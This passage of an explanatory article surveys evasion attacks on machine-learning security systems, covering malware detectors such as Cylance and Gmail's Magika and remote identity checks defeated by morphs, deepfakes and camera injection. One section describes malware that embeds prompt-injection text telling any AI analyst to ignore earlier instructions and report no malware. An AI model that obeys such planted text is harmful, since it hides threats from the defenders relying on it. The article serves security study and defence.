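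Hardening the detector was not worthwhile in this experiment. It forced the attacker to add more features, but the hardened detector still missed every successfully altered app. Before any attack, it caught only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), while the ordinary detector caught 5,330 (90%).

### Networks that take in raw bytes

When a model works directly on bytes, developers don't have to choose features, and attackers don't have to turn features back into a file. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) describes a 2018 attack by Kolosnjaji and colleagues on one of these models, MalConv. They added between 2 and 10 kilobytes to the end of a program. The program never uses the added bytes, so it runs as before. The attack evaded MalConv with high probability while changing less than 1% of each file.

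Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, tested similar attacks on several byte-level networks, adding at most 4 kilobytes. Detection rates dropped after 5 to 20 rounds of changes. They also attacked a model based on decision trees, which has no gradient to follow. Their software copied material from harmless programs into the malicious one, checked the score and kept the combinations that worked. It needed 10 to 500 queries but added about 700 kilobytes on average.

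They then altered a version of the Petya ransomware to fool the tree model and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of commercial scanners. The original was detected by 59 scanners and the altered version by 40, so an attack developed on a different model had stopped 19 products from recognising a famous piece of malware. It's hard to say how many of those products' models failed. In its criticism of a similar experiment, Securelist says that most products also use traditional detection, so an altered file may simply have stopped matching a signature.

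### The Cylance bypass

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a much simpler attack on a commercial product. Cylance's antivirus used a neural network to turn 7,000 features of a file into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). A second mechanism could override the network's score if the file closely resembled one on a short list of exceptions. The researchers suspected that Cylance had added the list to correct the model's mistakes.

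One exception was for a popular online game. Making malware resemble the game closely enough to qualify would have been difficult, because the comparison used thousands of features. But the researchers guessed that the network itself might have learned to give higher scores to files containing text from the game's program. When they added this text to the end of a well-known password-stealing tool, the tool still worked as before, and its score rose from −852 to 999.

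SecurityWeek reported a success rate of over 83% on 384 malicious files. Skylight reached 88.54% by adding the text more than once. Cylance's own tests gave 50%, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a warning from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that handles reports of software flaws. Even at 50%, an unskilled attacker could quickly find a file that worked. Skylight also ran altered files on computers protected by Cylance, and no check on the files' behaviour stopped them, so the product had no effective second layer of defence against this attack.

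Cylance issued an update three days after the disclosure. It added checks for tampering, reduced the model's reliance on features that carried too much weight and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company said it had fully fixed the flaw. But on 7 September Skylight said that the attack still worked on the home edition, and that it hadn't been able to check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers would still have many ways to exploit the remaining features, though it based this mainly on experience with image recognition. It advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside their models.

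### Kaspersky's tests on a model like its own

Researchers at Kaspersky tried a more systematic attack. They built a neural network similar to the one in the company's products and, according to Securelist, trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. With the threshold set to flag only one harmless file in 100,000, the network caught about 60% of the malware.

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that vendors often choose such cautious thresholds because so many of the files they check are harmless. If a vendor checked 10 million files and 1,000 were malicious, Kaspersky's network would catch 600 of the malicious files and flag about 100 harmless ones, so six in seven alerts would be real. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 100,000 harmless files. The strict threshold is sensible, but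 it leaves 40% of the malware for other parts of the product to catch.

With full knowledge of the network, the researchers got about 89% of the previously detected malware past it. They only added material to each file, to leave the original program intact. Adding text strings alone worked for 80% of files, and adding sections with suitable byte statistics worked for 73%. The additions had to suit the file, because adding one standard section to every file removed only 17% of detections, and using a small set of standard sections removed 25% to 30%. Unlike Skylight, Kaspersky found no single addition that worked on most files.

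The researchers then tested an attacker who could scan files with the product and knew which features its model used, but couldn't see the model itself. The attacker trained a substitute model on the product's verdicts and attacked the substitute. This sometimes worked better than attacking the real model, though it took more steps. The experiment only approximated how added text would change a file's features, but the researchers say this made almost no difference.

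Two defences failed, one that trained a second model on the first model's scores and one that added random noise to the training data. A third method scored each file several times with random parts of the network switched off, because altered files tended to get less consistent scores. It flagged half of the altered files, but also about 10% of the unaltered ones.

Securelist suggests another option, a network whose malware score can only rise when something is added to a file. An attacker then gains nothing from adding harmless-looking text or sections. This would block a common kind of attack, since He and colleagues found that query-based attacks generally add harmless features and leave the malicious ones in place. But harmless features can't lower a legitimate program's score either, so the detector may have to flag more harmless software or miss more malware.

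### A wrong turn inside Gmail

A model can weaken a malware detector even if its job isn't to recognise malware. Gmail uses a neural network, Magika, to identify an attachment's file type and send it to a suitable scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that small changes to a file could send it to the wrong scanner.

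Running every scanner on every attachment would be slow and take a lot of computing power, so Gmail first checks for known signatures, then uses Magika to identify the file's type, and then runs a scanner that specialises in that type. Google reported that Magika identified types 12% better than the earlier rules and let specialised scanners check 11% more files. But if an attacker gets Magika to mistake a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to recognise dangerous PDFs, and the attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

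Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google had also published the model with the same parameters that Gmail used, so the researchers could attack it with full knowledge of the model. Their software found the bytes that affected the result most, tried replacements and kept the most effective ones.

They used 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types that Magika then recognised. When they ignored whether the files would still work, changing 5 bytes misled Magika 90% of the time. They then took seven common formats, including PDF, Word and zip files, and changed only bytes that the file didn't need, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough for a 90% success rate, and with more changes the attack always worked. Magika reads only a small part of a large file, so 13 bytes make up nearly 1% of its input.

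With Gmail's permission, the researchers also tested the whole product by emailing an altered malicious PDF to a second account of their own. Gmail delivered it, and the file still opened as a PDF on a computer running Ubuntu.

The test shows that misleading Magika can help get malware delivered, but the 90% rate applies to Magika alone and is weak evidence of how often an attack on Gmail as a whole would succeed. The researchers had to remove the file's ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension straight to its PDF scanner. Some computers won't open the file without its extension, so the attacker may have to persuade the recipient to rename it. The researchers also had to get the file past an older, rule-based type checker, and they chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so that a signature wouldn't stop it.

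### Defending Magika

Nasr and colleagues next assumed that Google would keep Gmail's version of the model private. An attacker would then have to train substitutes and hope that an attack on them transferred. The researchers tried several ways of making this harder:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain with a different random seed | 35% of attacks succeeded with 10 changed bytes and one substitute; more substitutes raised the rate sharply |
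| Take the 1,536 bytes from secret positions | Success still exceeded 90% against attackers who trained many substitutes |
| Train on files with up to 10 altered bytes | Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%; larger changes still succeeded |
| Train on files with up to 15 altered bytes | Accuracy fell below 90% |
| Scramble the bytes with a secret key | 20% of attacks succeeded with 50 changed bytes and 512 substitutes |

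Training on altered files is called adversarial training. Even a drop in accuracy from 99% to 97% matters at Gmail's scale because it triples the number of ordinary files that Magika misidentifies.

Google chose the secret-key defence, which Gmail now uses. Gmail's software splits Magika's input into blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles each with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. Magika is trained on scrambled files, so it can still identify their types. An attacker without the key can't tell how changing a byte will alter the model's input, and a substitute model trained with another key poorly predicts Magika's behaviour. Full encryption would destroy the patterns Magika needs, and accuracy fell markedly as the researchers added rounds. One round takes less than a microsecond per file.

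A 20% success rate may still be useful to an attacker. If each attempt succeeded independently, an attacker who sent five differently altered files would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one past Magika. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that 50 bytes is not a natural limit, and they found that a large number of random changes could also mislead the defended model. An attacker who obtained the key, or who could make enough test queries, might succeed more often. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of Gmail's defences and to keep the published version from giving attackers an advantage.

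### When the malware changes

A detector also loses accuracy as malware authors adopt new methods and ordinary developers write new kinds of software. For years, published results hid much of this drift. In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues asked whether Android malware detection was a solved problem, since some papers reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

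They identified two common faults. Researchers often mixed old and new apps at random, so a model could learn from malware that appeared after the apps in its test. A real product never gets this help. Researchers also put far too much malware in their tests. Take a detector that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps:

| Malware in the test | Share of alerts that are real | F1 |
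|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.77 |

The detector is identical in both rows. TESSERACT, the researchers' testing software, trains detectors only on apps older than those in the test and keeps the proportion of malware realistic. The researchers used it to re-examine three published detectors on 129,000 apps from a three-year period, and concluded that unrealistic timing and malware proportions commonly inflated results. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even regular retraining may not keep performance steady.

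Newer benchmarks reflect some of these lessons. EMBER2024, which Joyce and colleagues released in 2025, covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats, and its test files are newer than its training files. A separate set contains malicious files that a group of antivirus products initially missed. This set is especially useful because a model that only recognises malware other products already catch adds little protection.

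Methods for detecting drift may also help against deliberate attacks. In a case study by He and colleagues, these methods flagged a large share of adversarial malware, probably because the alterations made the files unlike the training data. A vendor could send flagged files to a sandbox or an analyst. Blocking them all would be a mistake, because new versions of legitimate programs may also look unfamiliar.

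Vendors retrain their detectors on samples collected from public websites and customers' computers, so attackers can try to poison the training data. He et al. think that many proposed poisoning attacks, especially those that plant a backdoor, are impractical because they assume the attacker knows too much.

### Malware with a message for the analyst's AI

Security teams increasingly use language models to explain suspicious code, and some malware now contains text meant for those models. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a sample containing text directing any AI system that examined it to ignore earlier instructions and report no malware. The attack failed against the two OpenAI models that Check Point tested. The malware looked unfinished, so its author may have been experimenting.

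In December 2025, Koi Security found another case, a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package included a sentence telling readers that the code was legitimate and had passed tests in a sandbox. The sentence had no effect on how the package ran. People had downloaded the package nearly 19,000 times, but that doesn't show that the sentence helped it evade a scanner.

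A message in malware that addresses an AI analyst is a form of prompt injection. It takes so little effort that a malware author might include one even if it is unlikely to work. The message could also help expose the malware, because ordinary programs have little reason to address an AI analyst and a security product can treat the message as a warning sign. The product can also compare the language model's verdict with the program's behaviour in a sandbox, which the message doesn't change.

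### Missed malware and disabled computers

As with a phishing email, one missed file can give an attacker access to a whole network. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service disrupted hospital care across the country. A later review by the consultancy PwC found that antivirus software on the first infected computer had detected two hacking tools six weeks before the ransomware struck, but it was set only to raise an alert, and nobody acted in time.

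Letting the product block files automatically would help in a case like that, but it makes false alarms more dangerous. On 21 April 2010, a McAfee update wrongly flagged an essential Windows file as malware. Computers around the world lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly, and some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective operations. A faulty signature caused the error, but a model able to remove files could do similar damage. Smaller mistakes can also do harm. For example, if an antivirus product blocks a little-known company's installer, customers may assume that the company is distributing malware.

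In July 2024, a defective update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. Airlines, banks and hospitals were among those affected. The cause was a mismatch in the number of input fields, not a model's misjudgement. CrowdStrike's software expected 20 fields but the update provided 21, and the software crashed when it tried to read beyond the end of the list.

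### What antivirus tests measure

Independent laboratories such as AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs test complete products. They typically install each product on an ordinary computer with an internet connection, expose it to recent malware and record whether it stops the attack. They also count false alarms on harmless software, and some measure how much the product slows the computer. These tests reflect a customer's experience much more closely than a model's accuracy on stored files does, because signatures, behaviour monitoring and cloud checks can all help stop an attack.

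The results are less precise than they look. Suppose a product blocks all $n$ attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of a perfect result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A product that blocks all 400 attacks in a test could therefore still miss about 0.75% of attacks of that kind. A laboratory would need to test a product on about 300,000 harmless files without a false alarm to confirm a false-positive rate as low as Kaspersky's one in 100,000.

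Laboratories can test only with malware that somebody has already found, so malware that every product misses is unlikely to appear in the test. They also generally use the same attacks against every product, whereas a determined attacker can buy one product and alter the malware until the product misses it. AV-Comparatives runs a separate test with techniques from targeted attacks, but it has few cases.

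An ordinary test would probably have missed Cylance's weakness, because no tester had a reason to add text from a computer game to malware. The CERT Coordination Center advised developers to run known adversarial attacks on their own models. Kaspersky and Google have published results from such tests, but a customer comparing antivirus products will rarely find them.

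## Remote identity verification, from the mid-2010s

Until the mid-2010s, people who wanted to open a bank account usually had to show their passport to a clerk. Many banks now ask applicants to photograph the passport at home and take a selfie, and software compares the two. Governments, crypto exchanges and gambling sites use similar checks. These checks became more important during the COVID-19 pandemic, when meeting in person was risky. Like a malware author, the applicant supplies everything the software examines, and in this case also owns the camera that captures it.

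### Four checks on one applicant

A typical product inspects the document first. It reads the name and date of birth, checks that the layout and security features fit that type of document, and copies the photograph. Modern passports also contain a chip that many phones can read. The issuing state digitally signs the chip's data, so a forger can't alter the chip's photograph without invalidating the signature. *Remote Identity Proofing* (2022), a study by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, rates these chips as the strongest evidence a government document can offer.

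The product then compares the face in the selfie with the one in the document photograph. A trained model turns each image into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the product treats the two images as showing the same person.

A liveness test looks for signs that the selfie shows a living person rather than a picture of one. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive tests, which examine an ordinary image or video, from active ones, which require the person to blink or turn their head. Some tests look for involuntary signs of life, such as the slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat.

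Device signals come from the phone and the network. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set the rules for US federal agencies, recommend checking whether a phone number has recently moved to a new device and whether one device is making many applications. The product combines all this evidence and approves the applicant, refuses them or refers the case to a person.

Document inspection is often the weakest of these checks. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven commercial products on real identity documents from Maryland and California and on forgeries from its investigators' laboratory. Only one product met DHS's minimum standards for both security and ease of use, according to Biometric Update's trade news report *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted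 13.8% of the forgeries. Another rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the forgeries.

A criminal who can get a forged licence accepted doesn't need to disguise his face. A New Jersey man, who later pleaded guilty, claimed unemployment benefits in other people's names by sending the verification company ID.me forged driving licences with photographs of himself on them, sometimes in a wig. The face matcher worked correctly, because the selfie and the licence showed the same man.

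### How often face matchers are wrong

Let $s$ be the similarity score for two photographs and $t$ the threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the model accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it rejects:

$$\text{FMR}(t)=P(s\ge t\mid\text{different people}),\qquad \text{FNMR}(t)=P(s<t\mid\text{same person})$$

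Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so neither means much alone. NIST also calls a false non-match a "false negative", which can be confusing because in fraud detection that term means a missed crime, while here it means an honest person was turned away.

NIST, the US standards institute, regularly tests face matchers. It typically reports the FNMR, the share of genuine (same-person) pairs rejected, at a threshold where only one in a million comparisons between different people produces a match. In August 2020 the best algorithms rejected between 0.25% and 0.35% of genuine pairs in the visa and mugshot tests, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. Good face matching is no longer rare. By March 2026 NIST had tested more than 350 algorithms, and the one ranked 112th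 on border photographs rejected only 1.08% of genuine pairs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

According to the face-recognition company ROC (2025), the border test compares a photograph taken at a border with an earlier one. A selfie taken at home is harder to match to a small photograph on a worn driving licence. DHS tested 16 products on this task with 1,632 volunteers and ordinary smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Five met all the department's goals, but three rejected more than half of the genuine pairs, and some had trouble finding and cropping the photograph on the document.

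False match rates can also make a product look safer than it is, because they usually describe random pairs of people, and a thief with a choice of stolen documents wouldn't pick one at random. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that in the DHS test, the median product's false match rate was 11 times higher for impostors from the same demographic group as their victim. At that ratio, a product with an advertised rate of 1 in 10,000 would accept about 1 in 900 of these impostors. A thief who looks for the closest resemblance could presumably succeed more often.

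### Printed glasses and blended passports

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed that a person could fool a face-recognition model by wearing glasses with a pattern printed on the frames. They calculated the pattern with full knowledge of the model, using only colours that a printer could reproduce, and designed it to work even when the wearer moved slightly. The model identified one man wearing the frames as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images.

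The pattern was easy to see, but a bystander would probably have taken it for an ugly pair of glasses. The attack was influential because it worked on a real face in front of a real camera, whereas most earlier attacks had altered image files. It is less practical against a bank's identity check, because the models in the experiment chose among a limited set of known people, the researchers controlled the lighting, and a bank can ask applicants to take off their glasses.

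An attacker can use a morphed passport photograph to fool a face matcher without knowing anything about the model. The morph blends two people's faces so that it resembles both. One of them applies for a passport with it, and if the official accepts the likeness, the state issues a genuine passport that both can use. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni showed in 2014 that commercial face matchers would accept both people. In 2018, German activists from the Peng! Collective said they had obtained a real passport with a photograph blending one of their members with Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

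Checking the passport's chip doesn't expose a morph, because the state has signed the blended photograph. A stricter matching threshold would catch some morphs, since a blend resembles each person less than their own photograph does, but it would also reject more honest people. It is better to control how the photograph gets into the passport. Since May 2025, Germany has required applicants to have it taken at the passport office or by an approved photographer who submits it electronically.

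### Showing the camera a false face

A criminal who has someone else's genuine document must supply a face to match it. ENISA lists presentation attacks that use printed photographs, replayed videos, three-dimensional masks or deepfakes (synthetic images or videos of real people).

Liveness tests vary widely in how well they stop attacks. In 2024 DHS tested six active and 15 passive products with 660 volunteers and over 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Four products stopped every attack. On attacks with screens and printouts, the cheapest kind, the median error rate was 2%, but one product had an error rate of 88%.

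Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes a later round with six active and 12 passive products. Only one of the passive products kept its acceptance of attacks within the department's limit. These are the three best-known results:

| Product | Attacks accepted | Genuine people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
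| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | 6% |

People took 23 seconds on average to complete the Idemia test, and Paravision's software took 2.3 seconds to process an image. Identy.io stopped every attack but refused slightly more genuine people than DHS allows. DHS published the results without naming the companies, and these three chose to identify themselves. Companies that did badly had no reason to do so, so a bank that already uses one of their products may not learn of its poor performance from the published results.

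### Replacing the camera feed

The best liveness tests can easily recognise a video playing on a screen, so criminals look for a way to deliver the video without using the camera. Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, made this point in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*.

An attacker can use a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as an ordinary camera. People use such programs to add effects to video calls. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two versions of the attack. In the simpler one, the program plays a prepared video of the victim. In the other, a real camera films the attacker, and face-swapping software replaces his face with the victim's before passing the video on, so he can blink or turn his head when prompted.

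Even a perfect face matcher wouldn't stop a good face swap. The matcher only estimates whether the selfie and the document show the same face, and here they do, so "match" is the right answer. A more accurate matcher would force the criminal to produce a closer likeness, but it would accept that likeness with more confidence. The false claim is that the video shows the person now holding the phone, and the similarity score contains no information about that.

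The liveness test can fail at the same time. A test that looks for the edge of a screen or the texture of paper won't find either in injected video, because no screen or paper was used. A single fake video may therefore defeat two defences that seem independent.

A product can instead check where the video comes from. It can look for virtual cameras, ask for unpredictable movements, or flash colours on the phone's screen and check that they reflect off the face. These checks are generally stronger in a dedicated app, which can examine more of the phone than a web browser can. But the attacker controls the phone and may be able to alter the checking software, much as Cylance's customers could take its malware detector apart.

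### What the available tools can do

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (January 2026) examined 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera injection tools discussed on criminal forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Five of the face-swapping tools worked in real time, and three of those five offered a virtual camera or another way to feed their output into a live check.

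Most of the others were for jokes, social media or film-making. Six of the 17 preserved fine facial expressions well, none could clone a voice, and only two had special features for poor lighting, which worked mainly on still images and recorded video.

The researchers took these findings from the tools' websites and documentation and did not test the tools, so the count of five could be too high or too low. Sellers may exaggerate what their software can do, while the maker of an entertainment app has little reason to mention that it could help someone commit identity fraud.

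Three of the eight injection tools were free, and the others cost up to about $3,000. Four intercepted an app's requests to the phone's camera, three installed a virtual camera, and one combined several methods. Half worked only if the user first removed the phone's built-in security restrictions, a change that a verification app can often detect.

The injection tools' main difficulty was timing. Most struggled to keep up when a check asked for random movements, and only one had even partial success. Some could get past checks in a web browser, but they generally failed against modern apps that test their own integrity. The World Economic Forum describes this part of its work as high-level observation and aggregated testing, and it did not try the tools on every commercial product. Its finding that the tools were fairly limited seems plausible for early 2025. Faster face-swapping software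 would remove much of the timing difficulty, so banks shouldn't assume the tools are still this limited.

### Repeated attempts

As with altered attachments sent to Gmail, repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

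$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table applies this to the shares of attacks that the Paravision and Idemia products accepted in the DHS test:

| Number of tries | 1.7% chance per try | 3.3% chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 28.5% |
| 50 | 57.6% | 81.3% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 96.5% |

Limiting each identity to three tries protects the person whose identity is stolen more than it protects the bank. If each try has a 1.7% chance of success, the limit cuts a criminal's chance of opening an account in that person's name from 82%, with a hundred tries, to 5%. But a criminal who makes three tries with each of a hundred stolen identities can expect to open about five accounts, and has a 99.4% chance of opening at least one.

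To stop that, the bank has to count tries by device, network and face as well as by name. NIST recommends monitoring the number and pattern of applications over time. Criminals respond by using software that imitates many different phones and routing their traffic through other people's internet connections, so these limits make an attack harder but don't set a firm maximum on the number of tries.

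Real attempts aren't independent. A mask that fails because its edges are visible will probably fail again, and one that gets through may keep working until the vendor changes the product. So the formula overstates what an attacker gains by repeating one method, but it is more accurate when he tries many different ones. He also learns more if the product shows the reason for each refusal. The World Economic Forum recommends that vendors give banks short reasons such as "lip sync off", which should help the banks' reviewers, but a bank would be unwise to show these to the applicant.

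Retry limits also affect honest people. If a product wrongly refuses 10% of them on each try and the errors are independent, only one in a thousand will fail three times. But someone with a damaged licence or a poor camera may fail however many tries the product allows.

### How common the attacks are

Most figures on the growth of these attacks come from companies that sell defences against them. The World Economic Forum cites iProov, which reported a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024, and Jumio, which reported an 88% rise in 2025. Without the starting number, readers can't tell whether iProov's figure means a rise from 100 attacks to 883 or from 100,000 to 883,000. A company's count would also go up if it gained customers or improved its detector, even if criminals had changed nothing.

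In the government tests, DHS recruited the volunteers and staged the attacks, so the results measure how often a product fails when attacked, not how often attacks occur. The liveness tests used presentation attacks, so they can't confirm the vendors' claims about injection. A product that accepts 1.7% of masks and photographs might accept a much higher percentage of injected videos, or a lower one.

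Criminal cases at least show that real attackers use these methods. In 2021, Chinese prosecutors described how two people in Shanghai had bought photographs of faces and animated them to nod and blink. They used a phone with a hijacked camera to feed the videos into a tax authority's face check, then used the access to issue false invoices worth about 500 million yuan.

In February 2024 the security company Group-IB described GoldPickaxe, malware for iPhones and Android phones that targeted people mainly in Thailand. It posed as a government app, asked victims to photograph their identity documents and record a video of their face, and intercepted their text messages. Thai banks had recently begun to require a face check for larger transfers, which gave criminals a reason to steal face recordings. Group-IB believed the criminals used the recordings to make face swaps and log in to victims'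 bank accounts from their own phones.

That November, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) warned banks that reports of suspected deepfakes had risen since 2023. Many involved altered or synthetic photographs on identity documents, and criminals had laundered money through some of the accounts opened with them. FinCEN's warning signs included a customer using a third-party webcam plugin during a live check. In April 2025, Hong Kong police announced the arrest of eight people suspected of blending their own features into the photographs on lost identity cards to open bank accounts.

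These cases show that the threat is real, but they are a poor guide to its size. A bank can't report a false identity it doesn't detect, and it may later record an unpaid loan as ordinary bad debt.

### Honest people refused

Wrongful refusal is better documented, and it is more common than the face-matching figures suggest. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) asked 3,991 people in the United States to verify themselves on their own phones with five commercial products (*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*). One product refused 10.5% of these genuine applicants, three refused between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the fifth refused 53.1%.

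Three of the five used face matchers that NIST had tested, yet the results are much worse than 1%. An applicant has to pass every check, so the errors add up. If document inspection wrongly refuses 5% of people, face matching 1% and the liveness test 5%, then about 10.7% will fail at least one of them. Fatima and colleagues did not report which checks had caused the refusals.

Lighting accounts for some of the problem. Howard and colleagues photographed 634 volunteers on three models of smartphone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive liveness tests, which the vendors had set to refuse about 1% of genuine people. In good office light, with a member of staff helping, seven of the nine tests refused fewer than 3% of people on every phone. That number fell to four when people took their own pictures with an automatic app, and to one in dim light. One product refused nobody in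 office light but refused 66% of people photographed with an iPhone in dim light.

The statistical model gives more typical figures. A product that refuses 1.4% of genuine people in office light would refuse about 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in dim light. Many people presumably apply for accounts at home in the evening.

Errors were uneven across demographic groups for two of the five products that Fatima and colleagues tested. One refused 15.8% of applicants overall but more than 21% of Black applicants and of applicants with the darkest skin. The other refused unusually few Asian American and Pacific Islander applicants. Chance could explain any differences between groups for the remaining three, although one of these refused more than half of all applicants. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 people, so the study could have missed moderate differences. It also left out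 people who gave up before trying all five products, and they may have had the most trouble.

Biometric Update reports that in the 2024 DHS test, active liveness products failed 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. A bank that chooses an active test for its security may therefore turn away more of its older customers.

People who fail an identity check can lose a benefit payment or a job. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in the UK, lost access to his account in 2021 after the company told him that his selfies didn't match his profile picture. He brought a discrimination claim, which Uber settled in 2024. Uber denied that automated face checks were the reason he lost access, and the settlement did not resolve the question of bias.

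NIST requires identity services to give refused applicants a way to resolve the problem, and recommends offering help from a trained person. Criminals can use these options too. FinCEN's warning signs include customers who report technical trouble during a live check and ask to continue by another method. Honest customers with old phones do the same, so the person who takes over the check needs evidence beyond the same video.

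### What the standards test

The main standard for liveness tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, sets out how a laboratory should measure resistance to presentation attacks. The laboratory tries several kinds of attack, such as printed photographs and silicone masks, and reports how often the product accepted each kind. Separate results matter because an average over many easy attacks could hide a mask that always works. The laboratory also reports how often the product rejects genuine people.

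The standard doesn't set a pass mark. When a company advertises that it has "passed", a laboratory or certification scheme set the limit, and buyers need to know which attacks the test covered. A product that stops all 300 attacks in a test could accept about 1% of attacks of that kind, by the same calculation as for antivirus tests. The result doesn't show whether the product would stop injected video or a mask the laboratory didn't try.

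Under CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, a laboratory tests whether a product can detect injected images and videos and still accept genuine users. The specification excludes presentation attacks and doesn't evaluate the product's cryptographic protections, according to SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), a summary of the Swedish edition. A buyer therefore needs results from presentation-attack tests as well. iProov (2025) says it passed CEN/TS 18099 tests at the "High" level in September 2025. That year, the committee for an international version circulated the first working draft of ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025).

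NIST SP 800-63-4, the guidelines for US federal agencies, covers the whole identity service. The July 2025 revision added requirements to detect injection attacks, and assessors now have published criteria for checking them, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. It also lowered the maximum false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* described at the draft stage. For document inspection, it adopts a DHS recommendation to choose products with error rates below 10%, a limit that a product could meet while accepting 9% of forgeries.

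The guidelines require services to monitor how well their fraud checks work but only recommend independent testing by people who try to break in. Such testing is the most likely way to find an attack that combines a forged document, a face swap and a new phone. A certificate applies only to the version and settings that the laboratory tested. If a bank later lowers the threshold because too many customers complain, or offers the check in a web browser when the laboratory tested the app, the results may no longer apply.

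## Analysis of medical tests, from 2018

On 11 April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018) called it the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Software had marked suspicious areas on X-rays since the late 1990s, but a doctor still had to make the diagnosis.

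A patient nearly always wants the software to be right, unlike someone who opens an account with a stolen passport. The people with a reason to corrupt a medical test are therefore usually others, such as a dishonest clinic, an insurer or an intruder on the hospital's network.

### A retinal reading without a clinician

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina for years before the patient notices, and early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness. IDx-DR is software that checks for this damage in photographs of the patient's eyes, taken by staff at an ordinary doctor's office. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), it reports either that it detected more than mild disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it didn't and the patient should return in 12 months.

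The FDA based its decision on a trial with 900 people at primary care clinics. Specialists at a reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes for comparison. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the software detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease, with a plausible range of 81.8% to 91.2%. It correctly gave a negative result to 90.7% of the others. The software could use the photographs of 96.1% of participants.

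In the trial, 23.8% of participants had the disease, so about three in four referrals would be correct at those rates. At a clinic where only 10% of patients have it, about half of referrals would be correct. Patients referred needlessly have to attend an unnecessary appointment. About one in eight people with the disease get a negative result, and their next chance of detection is a year later, if they come back.

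The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the product as LumineticsCore and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. It also accepts contractual liability for the software's readings, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional. That liability gives the company a financial reason to improve the model. Rival products have followed, including AEYE-DS. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) evaluated it in three prospective studies with over 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, though several of the researchers work for its maker.

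### More than 1,600 authorisations

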